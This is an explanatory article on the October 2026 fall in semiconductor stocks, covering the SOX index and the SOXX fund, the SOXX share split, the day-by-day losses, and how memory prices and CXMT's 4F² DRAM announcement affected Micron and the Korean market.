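# The fall in semiconductor stocks in October 2026

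## What are SOX and SOXX, and how high had chip stocks risen before October 2026?

In October 2026 the shares of large US-listed semiconductor companies fell for eight trading days in a row, their longest such run since 2008, and ended the month about 15% lower. Semiconductor companies design or manufacture computer chips, or build the machines that make them. Their shares had risen more than 75% in the first nine months of the year, while technology companies spent heavily on data centers for artificial intelligence. The fall revived an argument about whether that spending could last.

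Most accounts of the fall quote either SOX, which is an index, or SOXX, which people often call an index too. SOXX is actually a fund, and it doesn't track SOX.

### An index and a fund

A stock index measures the combined value of a chosen list of shares. SOX, the PHLX Semiconductor Index, belongs to the exchange company Nasdaq. An older Nasdaq rulebook, *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Methodology*, defines the index's level as the sum of each member's latest price times a set number of shares, divided by a scaling number called the divisor. The level (13,217.82 on 6 October, for example) is not an amount of money or something anyone can buy, and only its percentage changes are meaningful.

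An exchange-traded fund, or ETF, is a pool of shares that investors buy into by buying the fund's own shares on a stock exchange. SOXX is the ticker symbol of the iShares Semiconductor ETF, which the asset manager BlackRock runs for a fee of 0.33% a year. iShares, BlackRock's fund brand, lists the fund's benchmark as the NYSE Semiconductor Index, which comes from a competitor of Nasdaq.

People confuse the two partly because SOXX used to track Nasdaq's index. It did so until 20 June 2021, according to iShares' *2024 Prospectus* (2024), and then switched to the index it follows now. Its name also used to include "PHLX", and its ticker stayed the same when the name changed.

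A fund's return can differ from its index's because the fund pays fees, holds some cash, and may own a representative sample of the index's shares instead of all of them. For SOXX the difference is small. In 2025 the fund returned 40.71% and its benchmark 41.22%, according to iShares (2026). So when the returns of SOX and SOXX differ by a percentage point or more within a month, it is probably because SOX and SOXX's benchmark give the same companies different weights, not because SOXX tracks its benchmark poorly.

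### Why the two differ

Each index covers the 30 largest US-listed chip companies that meet its rules and initially weights them by market capitalization (share price times number of shares). That method alone would produce an index dominated by Nvidia. In the index company MSCI's (2026) global chip index, which does not limit company weights as tightly, Nvidia made up 39% and Broadcom 15% on 30 April 2026.

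Both index providers therefore cap the weights. The largest company can make up at most 12% of SOX, the second 10%, the third 8%, and every other company 4%, according to Nasdaq's *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index* (2026). In the index SOXX tracks, the five largest companies can have up to 8% each and the others 4%, according to TradingView's *iShares Semiconductor ETF*. The cap on the fourth and fifth largest companies is twice as high for SOXX as for SOX, and the cap on the largest is two thirds as high.

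The effect is visible in the holdings. Invesco, another fund company, runs SOXQ, an ETF that does copy SOX. ETF Central's *Invesco PHLX Semiconductor ETF* lists SOXQ's weights.

| Company | SOXQ, which copies SOX (31 August 2026) | SOXX (30 June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 14.12% | 6.81% |
| Broadcom | 9.06% | 6.08% |
| Micron | 8.40% | 8.54% |
| Applied Materials | 4.67% | 5.77% |
| TSMC | 4.45% | 4.26% |
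| AMD | 4.03% | 8.09% |
| Intel | 3.50% | 6.33% |

The weights are from dates two months apart, so price changes explain some of the differences, but they can hardly explain why AMD's weight is twice as high in SOXX. At these weights, a 10% fall in Nvidia alone would lower the SOX fund by 1.4% and SOXX by 0.7%. The same fall in AMD alone would lower the SOX fund by 0.4% and SOXX by 0.8%.

Nvidia's 14.12% is above the 12% cap because Nasdaq applies the caps only when it rebalances the index each quarter. Between rebalancings, a stock that rises faster than the others gains weight. By 31 May, Micron had reached 11.76% of SOXQ, compared with Nvidia's 8.93%, according to Equibles' *SOXQ · Invesco PHLX Semiconductor ETF ETF*. The last rebalancing before the October fall took effect on 21 September.

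TSMC is small in the table for a company that made up 13% of MSCI's index because most of its shares trade in Taiwan. If a foreign company trades through depositary receipts (US certificates that stand for foreign shares), Nasdaq counts only the shares on deposit with the American bank.

These differences helped SOXX while chip stocks were rising. From the start of 2026 to the end of September, SOXX returned 89% and SOX rose 78%. Only the SOXX figure includes dividends, but they explain very little of the gap. The gap reversed in October, when AMD and Intel fell further than Nvidia. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that SOX lost 15.36% and SOXX 17.08%. VanEck's SMH, a fund with a heavier Nvidia holding, lost 14.21%. In November, Nvidia dropped by a quarter and SMH did worst of the three. Reports of "the fall in chip stocks" can therefore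 give different figures depending on which of the three they use.

### The SOXX share split

SOXX prices from autumn 2026 can be misleading because the fund split its shares three for one on 5 November, as Thoelcke (2026) had explained in advance in *SOXX Is Splitting 3-for-1 Again*. Each holder ended up with three times as many shares, each worth a third as much, so the split by itself changed nobody's wealth.

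SOXX fell 16% between 16 October and 30 November, from $164.46 to $137.91, with the October price divided by three to make the two prices comparable. The unadjusted October price was $493.39, which would give a fall of 72%.

The split took effect on 5 November, the same day that SOX fell 12.25%, according to International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026). SOXX fell 12.88% to $130.96 a share, according to split-adjusted figures from iShares. An unadjusted chart combines the split and the crash into a single drop of about 71%. Thoelcke had told readers that a much lower quote that day would reflect only the split, but holders also lost about an eighth of their investment.

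SOXX prices from before 5 November 2026 need dividing by three to be comparable with later ones, unless the data service has already adjusted them for the three-for-one split. The year's high shows whether it has, since it is about $656 in unadjusted data, such as Equibles' *SOXX · iShares Semiconductor ETF ETF*, and about $218 in adjusted data. SOXX also split three-for-one on 7 March 2024, so unadjusted prices from before then need dividing by nine. SOX needs no such correction, and percentage changes can be compared as long as both prices used to calculate them reflect the same splits.

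### Who sells what, and who pays whom

The companies in these indexes sell very different things, and many of them sell to each other. The simplest way to understand how they relate is to trace who pays whom.

It starts with an AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which rents computing power from a hyperscaler. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. They buy most AI chips, both for their own AI work and to rent out. Their spending on data centers and the chips inside them is capital spending, meaning money spent on long-lived assets.

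Much of that money goes to Nvidia, which designs the processors that do most of the world's AI computing. AMD sells competing AI processors. It also sells central processors, the general-purpose chips that run PCs and servers. Broadcom sells networking chips that link processors, and helps large customers design their own AI chips. Intel mainly sells central processors and still makes many of its chips in its own factories.

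Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom outsource most of their manufacturing and pay the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make their most advanced chips. AI processors also need memory. Micron makes DRAM, the main working memory of computers, and high-bandwidth memory, which is DRAM stacked in layers and placed next to the AI processor.

TSMC, Micron and Intel buy their factory machines from equipment makers such as ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. ASML's machines print circuit patterns onto silicon, Applied Materials and Lam Research make machines that add and remove thin layers of material, and KLA sells inspection tools.

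Each company's capital spending is revenue for its suppliers. If the hyperscalers stop raising their budgets, chipmakers stop growing and have little reason to order more machines, so equipment makers can lose sales even while demand for chips holds steady. Thoelcke calls AI data center spending the biggest driver of SOXX's returns, and says the warning sign would be a large cloud provider holding its spending plans flat or cutting them.

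Price is a second weak point. Thoelcke cites Semiconductor Industry Association figures that put worldwide chip revenue at $298.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up 79% from a year earlier. Average selling prices rose 57%, which implies that the number of chips sold grew by only about 14%. Higher average prices can reflect a shift toward more expensive products as well as higher prices for the same ones, so this split between price and volume is approximate. Still, price increases can reverse much faster than a factory can close, and an industry that earned most of its growth this way has more to lose when buyers hesitate. Revenue is also a poor early warning of a downturn, since Thoelcke notes that in 2022 unsold chips piled up while industry revenue was still near its record.

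### Forward earnings and the forward multiple

Investors usually judge whether a share is cheap by comparing its price with the company's profit per share, so a $500 share is not necessarily more expensive than a $50 one. For fast-growing companies, they tend to use forward earnings, which are analysts' average estimate of a company's profit over a coming year. The forward multiple is the share price divided by forward earnings per share.

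Suppose a share costs $100 and analysts expect the company to earn $5 per share, so the forward multiple is 20. If the price drops to $80 and the analysts keep their estimate, the multiple falls to 16. The whole price drop is then due to what traders call multiple compression, meaning that investors are paying less for the same expected profit. If the analysts had cut their estimate to $4 as the price fell, the multiple would still be 20. The shareholder loses $20 either way, but in the second case the share is no cheaper relative to expected profit.

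The other common version, the trailing multiple, uses the profit of the past twelve months. The two can differ widely. In mid-November 2026, Stock Analysis' *Invesco PHLX Semiconductor ETF (SOXQ)* showed the fund that tracks SOX at 27.04 times past earnings and 15.17 times expected earnings. If both figures average the companies in the same way, analysts were expecting profits to rise by about 78%. An investor who thought 15 times earnings was a low price was relying on that forecast, because if profits stayed flat, the price would be 27 times earnings.

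### From 7,083 to 14,635, and part of the way back

SOX more than doubled in under six months, from 7,083.13 at the end of 2025 to a record close of 14,634.72 on 22 June 2026. In *Chip stocks fall after extended rally*, Capelouto (2026) reported that chip stocks dropped on 4 June, less than three weeks before that record, as doubts surfaced about whether the AI spending boom could last.

The gains were very uneven. On 17 July, after the July fall had begun, the memory maker Micron was still up 209% for the year, while Nvidia, the industry's most valuable company, was up only 10%, according to ABC News' *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (2026).

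In July SOX fell 20.6%, more than it would in October. Analysts told ABC News that investors had sold mainly to lock in large gains. They also pointed to doubts that AI would earn back its enormous costs, and to the prospect of higher interest rates, which would make borrowing for data centers more expensive.

ABC News collected these opinions with two weeks of July still to go, but one detail in its report gives some support to the doubts about spending. On 16 July TSMC beat expectations for profit and revenue and said it would raise its capital spending, which should be good news for the equipment makers that earn revenue from it. Yet the next afternoon TSMC was down more than 3% and the equipment maker Applied Materials was down 4.6%. Investors who trusted the boom would probably have welcomed the announcement. A single day's prices can't settle whether the doubts were justified, though,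 and Micron rose 3.5% that same afternoon.

SOXX's recovery came mostly in September, when the fund gained 11.23%, according to iShares. It still lost 11.26% over the three months from July to September. Together, these returns imply that SOXX was about 20% below its end-of-June level at the end of August. It gained almost nothing in August, then made back nearly half of the loss in September.

SOX finished September at 12,628.62 and rose another 4.7% in the first four trading days of October, closing at 13,217.82 on 6 October. That was 87% above its level at the start of the year and a little under 10% below the June record. It fell on each of the next eight trading days.

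## What happened to chip stocks in October 2026, day by day?

October 2026 had 22 trading days. SOX rose 4.7% over the first four, fell on each of the next eight, and lost another 4% over the last ten, which included a one-day drop of 6.7%. It ended the month down 15.36%.

SOX fell 19.1% from its peak close on 6 October to the end of the month. Its loss for the whole month was smaller only because the index rose over the first four sessions.

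EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026) gives Nasdaq's closing levels for 6, 16 and 19 October, and EconoTimes' *Semiconductor Index Drops 6.7% as Nasdaq Slides on AI Spending Doubts* (2026) gives the level for 22 October. The month-end levels are from Ehsan. Values marked "about" in the table are calculated from a known close and a known percentage change. SOXX prices are on a pre-split basis, before the November share split. Its two month-end prices are calculated by tripling its 30 November price to undo the split and working back from there.

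| Date | SOX close | SOX change on the day | SOXX close | Single stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 30 September | 12,628.62 | | about $569 | |
| Tue 6 October | 13,217.82 | | $589.45 | |
| Fri 9 October | about 12,510 to 12,660 | | | |
| Thu 15 October | about 11,580 | | about $515 | |
| Fri 16 October | 11,137.29 | −3.8% | $493.39 | Micron −5.63%, AMD −5.95%, Nvidia −1.43% |
| Mon 19 October | 11,316.34 | +1.61% | | Micron +4.18% in the afternoon |
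| Wed 21 October | about 11,500 | | | |
| Thu 22 October | 10,731.98 | −6.7% | | |
| Fri 30 October | 10,688.80 | more than −7% at 11:37 a.m. | about $471 | Micron −5.01%, AMD −9.64%, both at 11:37 a.m. |

The SOXX fund lost 17.08% in October, 1.7 percentage points more than the SOX index. Nearly half of that gap opened in the first four sessions, before the fall began, when SOXX gained about 3.7% and SOX gained 4.7%.

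### The eight sessions from 7 to 16 October

The SOX fell 15.7% over these eight sessions, an average of 2.1% per session. The second week was much worse than the first. Reuters put the loss for 12 to 16 October at more than 11%, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Gains 1.61% After Weekly Loss Exceeded 11%* (2026).

That is enough to estimate the loss of the first three sessions. If SOX lost exactly 11% that week and finished at 11,137.29, it must have started from about 12,514, which is 5.3% below the 6 October close. If it lost 12%, it started from about 12,656, which is 4.3% below. So SOX lost roughly 5% from Wednesday 7 to Friday 9 October, and more than twice that in the following week. (The two losses add up to slightly more than 15.7% because the second is a percentage of a smaller number.)

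Friday 16 October accounts for 3.8 percentage points of the second week's loss, which leaves about 8 points for Monday to Thursday. The split across those four days is less clear. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index drops 3.6% to its lowest level* (2026) gives a loss of 3.6% for Thursday 15 October, but its source is a social media post from 9:35 that morning, five minutes after the market opened, so the closing loss could have been larger or smaller.

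By Thursday's close SOX was about 21% below its June record. Traders usually call a fall of 20% or more from a peak a bear market. On 13 October, 22 of the 30 companies in the index were already more than 20% below their own highs, nearly all of which dated from May or June, according to *AI热潮突然降温！芯片股遭遇16个月最惨连跌，华尔街开始动摇* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance site 金融界. Applied Materials was the worst performer in the S&P 500 that day and had fallen for six sessions in a row. The South Korean memory maker SK Hynix, which is not in SOX, had fallen for seven sessions in a row, losing 19.5%.

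Shares in almost every kind of chip company fell on 16 October, the last day of the run. *Chip Stocks Just Fell 8 Days in a Row* (Ehsan, 2026) lists losses of between 5.5% and 6% for AMD, Intel, Micron and Marvell, which sells networking chips for data centers. The equipment makers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials each lost about 5%, and Broadcom lost 4.52%. Nvidia lost only 1.43%. SOXX, which holds less Nvidia and more AMD and Intel than SOX, fell 4.14%, slightly more than SOX.

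SOXX fell 16.3% over the eight sessions, from $589.45 to $493.39, and AMD fell 19%. After the decline, SOX was still 57% above its level at the start of the year.

### Eight sessions or nine?

Reports disagreed about how long the losing streak lasted. Holloway (2026) pointed this out in *Chip Stocks' Losing-Streak Claims Diverge as SOXX Slides 11.6%*, the day after the streak's last daily decline. Counting SOX and SOXX separately resolves most of the disagreement.

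The SOX index closed lower eight trading days in a row, from 7 to 16 October. Reuters also counted eight.

SOXX probably fell for nine sessions in a row, from 6 to 16 October. 金融界 reported that the fund's fall on Tuesday 13 October was its sixth in a row, so the streak began on 6 October, one session before SOX started falling. SOXX lost 4.14% on 16 October. It very likely fell on 14 and 15 October too, since SOX fell on both days and the fund and the index hold mostly the same companies.

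This count depends on SOXX having closed above $589.45 on 5 October. The fund started the month weaker than SOX, which is consistent with a small loss on the 6th, when SOX did not fall. But this is weak evidence, because different weights can also make the fund lag the index on days when both rise.

Someone could also get nine falls by mistakenly counting the nine closing prices from 6 to 16 October instead of the eight falls between them.

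Whether the fall lasted eight or nine sessions makes little difference to the size of the loss. Ehsan's figure of a 16% fall in SOXX over eight sessions is correct either way, because it is measured from the close on 6 October. It excludes any loss on 6 October itself.

Headlines also differed on how long it had been since the last comparable streak, because they were published on different dates. 金融界 called SOXX's six-session losing run its longest since the one that ended on 23 May 2025, which was true on 13 October. Three sessions later, the last comparable streak was from 2008.

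### Compared with 2008

Reuters called the eight-session run the SOX's longest since October 2008.

It is a little surprising that chip stocks had gone eighteen years without a losing streak of eight or more sessions. That period contains about 4,500 sessions, and if each were a fair coin toss, such a streak would occur about nine times. Chip stocks presumably rose on somewhat more days than they fell, which lowers the expected number, but probably not to zero. So the streak was rare in practice but doesn't need an extraordinary explanation. Its length also doesn't reflect the size of the losses, since eight falls of 0.1% would have set the same record.

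Chip stocks clearly fell further in the autumn of 2008. SOX lost 13.02% in September 2008, 21.97% in October and 17.22% in November, according to Ehsan. Over the three months it fell from 352.82 to 198.24, a loss of 44%. The 15.36% loss in October 2026 was larger than the loss in September 2008 but smaller than those in the following two months.

October was not even the worst month of 2026, since SOX had lost 20.6% in July.

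SOX fell by about 770 points on 22 October 2026 alone, more than twice its level at the end of August 2008, so a comparison in points would be misleading.

### From 19 to 30 October

The losing streak ended on Monday 19 October, when SOX rose 1.61%. The index had been up 2.8% that afternoon, led by memory and storage companies. Sandisk was up 7.23% and Micron 4.18% at that point, according to EconoTimes' *Storage Shares Rise as Chip Index Ends Eight-Session Slide* (2026). SOX closed 179 points higher, recovering less than a tenth of the 2,081 points it had lost since 6 October.

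SOX gained about another 1.6% over the next two sessions. Then on Thursday 22 October, the day after Meta's results, it fell 6.7% to 10,731.98. That loss was about twice what the index had regained since the 16th, and it left SOX 3.6% below its level at the end of the streak.

Reuters reported that the fall was SOX's steepest in one day since 23 June, the day after its record close. It was the worst day of October up to that point, and it came after the streak had ended. Despite its losses, July had no single day as bad.

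The next large fall came on Friday 30 October, after Intel's results. At 11:37 a.m. SOX was down more than 7% and Intel was down 28.33%, according to EconoTimes' *Intel Leads Semiconductor Selloff as Philadelphia Index Falls More Than 7%* (2026). Qualcomm, Sandisk and Arm were each down about 11%, AMD 9.64%, Broadcom 5.36% and Micron 5.01%. More than four hours of trading remained, so the closing losses may have been quite different.

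SOX closed at 10,688.80 on 30 October, only 0.4% below its close on 22 October, so it must have recovered a good deal in between. If it was still down about 7% at the close, it had closed near 11,500 on 29 October, roughly its level on the 21st. In that case, the index fell from about 11,500 to about 10,700 in a single day twice within seven sessions.

At the end of October, SOX was 27% below its June record but still up 51% for the year. Fortune (2026) put the index 23% below its record at the end of July, after a two-day rally of 8.3%, which implies a level of about 10,400 just before that rally. October's fall erased the whole recovery of August, September and early October, but the index ended the month slightly above its level before the July rally.

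### The rest of the stock market

The S&P 500, which covers about 500 large US companies, set an all-time high on 6 October. SOX reached its highest close of the month that day, though not a record, and the two indexes then diverged.

By 19 October, the S&P 500 was down 1.6%, according to EconoTimes. It rose about 0.4% that day, so it had been down about 2% when the chip stocks' losing streak ended on 16 October. The SOX semiconductor index fell nearly eight times as much over the same eight sessions.

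Even this comparison understates the gap between chip stocks and the rest of the market, because the S&P 500 includes Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron, AMD and Intel. If chip companies made up an eighth of the index and fell as much as SOX did, they would account for all of its 2% fall. Their actual contribution depends heavily on Nvidia, which is by far the largest of them and fell less than the others on the day the streak ended.

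On Friday 9 October, SOX fell for a third session while the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite (nearly all the shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange) each rose 0.6% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which follows 30 large companies, rose 0.8%, according to Altoona Mirror's *Street finishes record week with gains, others indecisive* (2026). TheStreet Pro's *A Broad Friday Rally Takes the S&P 500 Just Below Record Highs* reported that nine of the S&P 500's 11 sectors gained. Shares of small companies, however, had just fallen for a fifth week in a row, their first such streak since 2022.

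The following week was bad for the wider market too. On 16 October the S&P 500 lost 1.1% and the Nasdaq Composite 2.1%, and both finished their worst week in more than two months, according to Associated Press figures in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 10/16/2026* (2026). Ehsan reports that technology stocks lost over a trillion dollars that day. Still, investors did not seem to expect a general crash. The VIX, which measures the volatility traders expect in the S&P 500, was 16.46 on 15 October, after seven straight losses for SOX. That is below 20, the level Ehsan says signals high fear.

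The Dow moved in the opposite direction to chip stocks on at least three days. It rose on the 9th and 22nd, when chip stocks fell, and slipped on the 19th, when SOX rebounded. On the 22nd the Dow gained only 11.89 points, on an index of almost 53,000, while SOX lost 6.7%. The S&P 500 fell 1.2% that day, its worst day since July, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026). Even so, more US stocks rose than fell.

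### The "monthly" losses at Micron and AMD

Some accounts put Micron's loss for the month at about 14% and AMD's at about 13%. These figures look too small, because Micron lost 14.6% in the week to 16 October alone and AMD lost 19% in eight sessions.

The likely explanation is that "monthly" here means a period of about a month ending in mid-October, and not the calendar month. Such a period starts before the 6 October peak, so the gains before the peak offset part of the fall after it. SOXX shows how much the choice of dates matters:

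| Period | SOXX's loss |
|---|---|
| 6 to 16 October (eight sessions) | 16.3% |
| 30 September to 16 October | about 13.2% |
| 20 days to 16 October | 11.6% |
| 30 September to 30 October (calendar month) | 17.08% |

Holloway's 20-day figure covers the period from about 18 September, because 20 days in market usage normally means 20 trading sessions, or about a calendar month.

AMD's numbers fit this pattern. If the stock lost 19% from 6 October but only 13% over the longer period, it must have risen about 7% between the start of that period and the peak. That is plausible, because SOXX rose 4% to 6%, depending on which of the two earlier starting dates is used. Both dates fit about equally well, so the 13% could cover either a rolling month or October to date.

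Micron fell 14% over the month, including a 14.6% fall in the last week, from Monday 12 to Friday 16 October. On these figures, the stock rose less than 1% from the start of the period to 9 October, so practically all of the monthly loss came in that last week.

A mid-October figure leaves out the month's last ten sessions, including the falls of the 22nd and the 30th. Over the full calendar month, SOX lost 15.36% and SOXX lost 17.08%, but these figures don't show how much Micron or AMD lost individually.

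## Why did Micron and the other memory makers fall?

Just before the week in which Micron fell 14.6%, its Chinese competitor CXMT announced progress on a denser kind of memory chip, and many reports linked the fall to the announcement. The news probably caused some of the fall, but chip stocks had already fallen for three sessions before it came out, and SOX's two worst days that week came several days after it.

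### How memory prices work

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate the DRAM market. DRAM makers follow shared technical standards, so server operators can usually swap one maker's modules for another's. Buyers therefore have little reason to pay one supplier much more than another, and prices rise and fall for all the makers together.

Memory supply adjusts slowly, while demand can change within months. A new memory factory takes three to five years to build, so the supply of 2028 depends mostly on decisions from 2023 to 2025. Companies can get more out of existing factories by upgrading them, but only gradually. When demand jumps, buyers who can't finish a server or a laptop without memory bid against each other for the limited supply, and the price can double.

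High prices encourage all the memory makers to build factories at the same time. By the time the factories open, the makers have already spent most of the money, so they keep producing as long as the price of memory covers the cost of running the factories. If demand has not kept up, the price can fall a long way before anyone cuts output.

Profits swing even more than prices. Suppose a chip costs $4 to make and sells for $10. If the price drops 23%, to $7.70, the profit drops 38%, from $6 to $3.70. In practice, the cost per chip also tends to fall and makers sell more chips each year, so the drop in profit may be smaller. This sensitivity to prices is why a forecast about 2028 can move Micron's share price in 2026, and partly why Micron looked cheap relative to its expected earnings.

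### The shortage of 2026

The jump in demand came from AI. China Daily's *Chinese memory chip stocks surge* (2026) attributes the memory boom to a global shortage and to AI demand for high-bandwidth memory. That demand helped cause the shortage, because high-bandwidth memory competes with ordinary DRAM for the same factories and needs more silicon per bit. If it needed three times as much, and makers moved a fifth of their production to it, the supply of ordinary DRAM would fall by 20% and the industry's total output of bits would fall by 13%, even with every factory running at full capacity.

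Memory prices rose sharply in the first quarter of 2026. A 64-gigabyte server module cost about 150% more than in the previous quarter, according to *Memory stocks surge on report of massive DRAM price increases*. Prices rose about 130% for phone memory and about 180% for notebook memory, when analysts had expected about 100%. Jordan Klein, an analyst at the bank Mizuho, did not expect much new supply until late 2026 or 2027.

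The shortage had not eased by the autumn. On 1 October, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* (Swain, 2026) reported that Micron had already committed most of its supply for the following year and that firms tracking the market expected prices to keep rising into 2027.

CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), China's largest DRAM maker, gained market share during the shortage. Its share of the DRAM market was 10% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 8% in the previous quarter and 4% a year earlier. Dow Jones' *Micron and China Chip Makers Fight for Market Share* cited these figures from the research firm Counterpoint and said Micron was holding its own while SK Hynix was having more trouble. So investors had reason to worry about CXMT at least five weeks before its October announcement.

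### CXMT and the 4F² cell

On Saturday 10 October, CXMT's president, Cao Kanyu, said at an industry conference in Shanghai that the company expected to launch server memory using a "4F²" DRAM cell around the end of the year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Micron Stock Dips 4% On Chinese Competitor's Breakthrough* (2026). The product would be DDR5, a standard type of server memory.

A DRAM cell stores one bit. It consists of a capacitor, which either holds an electric charge or doesn't, and a transistor that connects the capacitor to the chip's wiring. The cells form a grid, with one cell wherever a horizontal wire crosses a vertical one.

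F is the smallest feature size that a factory can print, such as the width of the thinnest wire. If the wires and the gaps between them are each F wide, the wires repeat every 2F, so the smallest cell that fits where two wires cross is 2F by 2F, or 4F². The usual cell today measures 3F by 2F, or 6F², because its transistor lies sideways in the silicon and takes up extra area. A 4F² design stands the transistor upright, in line with the capacitor.

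At the same F, the new cell takes up a third less area, so 50% more cells fit in the same space. The whole chip shrinks by less, because it also contains circuits that read and write the cells. If the cells cover 60% of a chip, shrinking them by a third shrinks the chip by 20%.

The design is especially attractive to a company whose factories can't print the finest features. For example, a 4F² cell with an F of 16 nanometers takes up 1,024 square nanometers, only slightly more than the 1,014 of a 6F² cell with an F of 13 nanometers. (These are not CXMT's own sizes.) A company with features more than a fifth larger than a competitor's could therefore pack its cells almost as tightly, if it could manufacture the upright transistors reliably.

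Whether CXMT can do so is unclear, because it did not disclose the new memory's specifications or how much it planned to make. A launch "around year-end" could mean mass production or a small batch for customers to test.

ChinaTechNews.com cites a Wall Street Journal report that CXMT is two to three generations behind Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. It also cites Barron's as saying that CXMT's chips cost as much as Korean or Western ones despite being less advanced. This is somewhat reassuring for Micron, because CXMT was not undercutting its rivals. But those prices may only reflect the memory shortage, and CXMT could well cut them once the shortage ends.

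A rough calculation suggests that the new cell alone would add little to world supply. If CXMT, with 10% of the market, converted all its production to 4F² and got the full 50% more bits from it, world supply would rise by about 5%, though market share may not match the share of bits exactly. The conversion would also take years. CXMT's ordinary growth looks like the bigger threat. Its market share rose by six percentage points in a single year, it raised $8.6 billion by listing its shares in Shanghai in July, and its production capacity was approaching Micron's.

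### Will the shortage last through 2028?

Investors disagreed about CXMT partly because they already disagreed about how long the shortage would last.

Kevin Cassidy, an analyst at the brokerage Rosenblatt, said that CXMT would not change the balance between supply and demand. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also disagreed with the pessimists. Nvidia buys large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, so Huang is well placed to judge demand for it, but he benefits from confidence in AI spending.

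Micron made the most emphatic forecast. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, has said that memory will be even scarcer in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Micron CEO says memory supply gets even tighter in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Micron knows its order book better than outsiders do, but it also benefits if customers believe the forecast, because a customer who expects a shortage is more willing to sign a long contract at a high price. Dell has less reason to talk the price up because it has to buy memory, and its chief executive warned that the shortage could last until 2030. TechRadar's *Chinese chipmaker could hugely ramp up RAM production in 2028* reports his warning alongside forecasts of a surge in Chinese output.

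Research firms were more pessimistic about prices. Counterpoint expected DRAM prices to fall about 23% in 2028. In September, the Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expected the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 and the memory market to keep growing through 2028, with a possible pullback in 2029 (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*). In late November, after the fall, TrendForce forecast stable prices in 2027 and lower ones in 2028 (Morales, 2026, *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*).

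Micron, TrendForce and Counterpoint largely agree about 2026 but disagree about 2028. Micron expects memory to be scarcer then than it is now, while TrendForce and Counterpoint expect it to be cheaper. CXMT's plans concern 2028, which helps explain why its announcement could move share prices even though it gave no specifications or volumes.

Memory would still be expensive after a 23% fall in prices. A server module that went from $100 to $250 in early 2026 and then lost 23% would cost about $193. Shareholders would mind anyway, because Micron's share price had risen far more than that on the expectation of large profits.

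Investors were worried about oversupply before October. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reported in July that a rally in memory stocks had stalled because investors were considering whether spending on AI data centers could eventually lead to oversupply. CXMT's announcement may have made that worry look more urgent.

### How much of the fall can CXMT explain?

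The order of events limits how much of the fall CXMT could have caused. The table includes the Kospi, South Korea's main stock index, which depends heavily on Samsung and SK Hynix. Its figure for 13 October comes from The Bull's *KOSPI Megacaps Hammered as China Breakthrough Triggers Fifth Straight Decline* (2026), and the SOX figure for 14 October comes from 金融界's *亚洲股市10月15日大幅下挫，韩国交易所启动SIDECAR暂停Kospi程序化卖盘* (2026). Values marked "about" are calculated from other figures. Seoul's trading day ends before New York's begins, so Seoul's prices on the 15th reflect New York's trading on the 14th.

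| Date | SOX | Micron | Kospi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 October | about −5% | | fell on the 7th and 8th |
| Mon 12 October | about −2% to −4% over the 12th and 13th | about −3.9%, to $989.04 | fell |
| Tue 13 October | (see above) | | −5.46% |
| Wed 14 October | −4.3% | | about −0.4% |
| Thu 15 October | about −1% or less | about $931 at the close | −7.57% |
| Fri 16 October | −3.8% | −5.63%, to $878.84 | |

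SOX had lost about 5%, nearly a third of its eight-session loss, before CXMT made any statement. Korean stocks began falling even earlier. The Kospi's losing streak began on 6 October, and SK Hynix's run of seven losing sessions up to 13 October must have begun by 5 October.

On Monday 12 October, the first session after the announcement, Micron closed at $989.04, down about 3.9%. ChinaTechNews.com reported that SK Hynix fell more than 4% and Western Digital, which makes storage devices, about 2%. These losses fit the CXMT explanation well, because the companies that compete directly with CXMT fell the most. SOX lost between 2% and 4% in total over the 12th and 13th.

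It then lost more than that on the 14th alone, the day the US government reported higher inflation than economists had expected. Micron's largest known loss of the week was on Friday the 16th, six days after CXMT's announcement. It's hard to see why investors would react most strongly on the sixth day when they had learned nothing more about the new chip, even if they can take a few days to absorb news.

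The losses at other companies also point to a broader cause than worry that CXMT would push down memory prices. AMD fell slightly more than Micron on the 16th, even though it doesn't make memory. Dell fell 11.27% on the 14th, even though it would benefit from cheaper memory.

Over the whole week, Micron lost about three percentage points more than SOX. That gap is a reasonable first estimate of how much of its loss was specific to memory. It could be too high, since Micron tends to swing more than the index, or too low, since Micron is part of SOX and worries about memory may have spread to other chip stocks.

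Micron's fall also followed a steep rise. On 12 October its shares were up about 245% for the year. By 16 October the gain had shrunk to about 208%, almost exactly what it had been in mid-July.

### The crash in Seoul on 15 October

The worst day for memory makers was Thursday 15 October in Seoul. SK Hynix fell 11.06% to 1,262,000 won and Samsung fell 9.48% to 210,000 won, according to *Black Thursday* (Lee, 2026). The Kospi fell 7.57%, which wiped out nearly 400 trillion won ($298 billion) of market value. The index had lost about 20% in seven sessions and closed 41% below its June record.

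The Korea Exchange has two measures for limiting trading during sharp falls, and it used both that day. The first, called a sidecar, restricts computer-driven selling when a contract tied to the Kospi's largest companies is down at least 5% for one minute. It took effect at 9:07 a.m., shortly after the market opened, for the 27th time that year. The second, a circuit breaker, stops all trading when the Kospi itself is down at least 8% for one minute. It halted the market for 20 minutes at 12:38 p.m. The Kosdaq, a second Korean market with many technology companies, had stopped 15 minutes earlier. The last day on which both markets had halted was 29 July, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge 8 pct, triggering consecutive circuit breakers* (2026).

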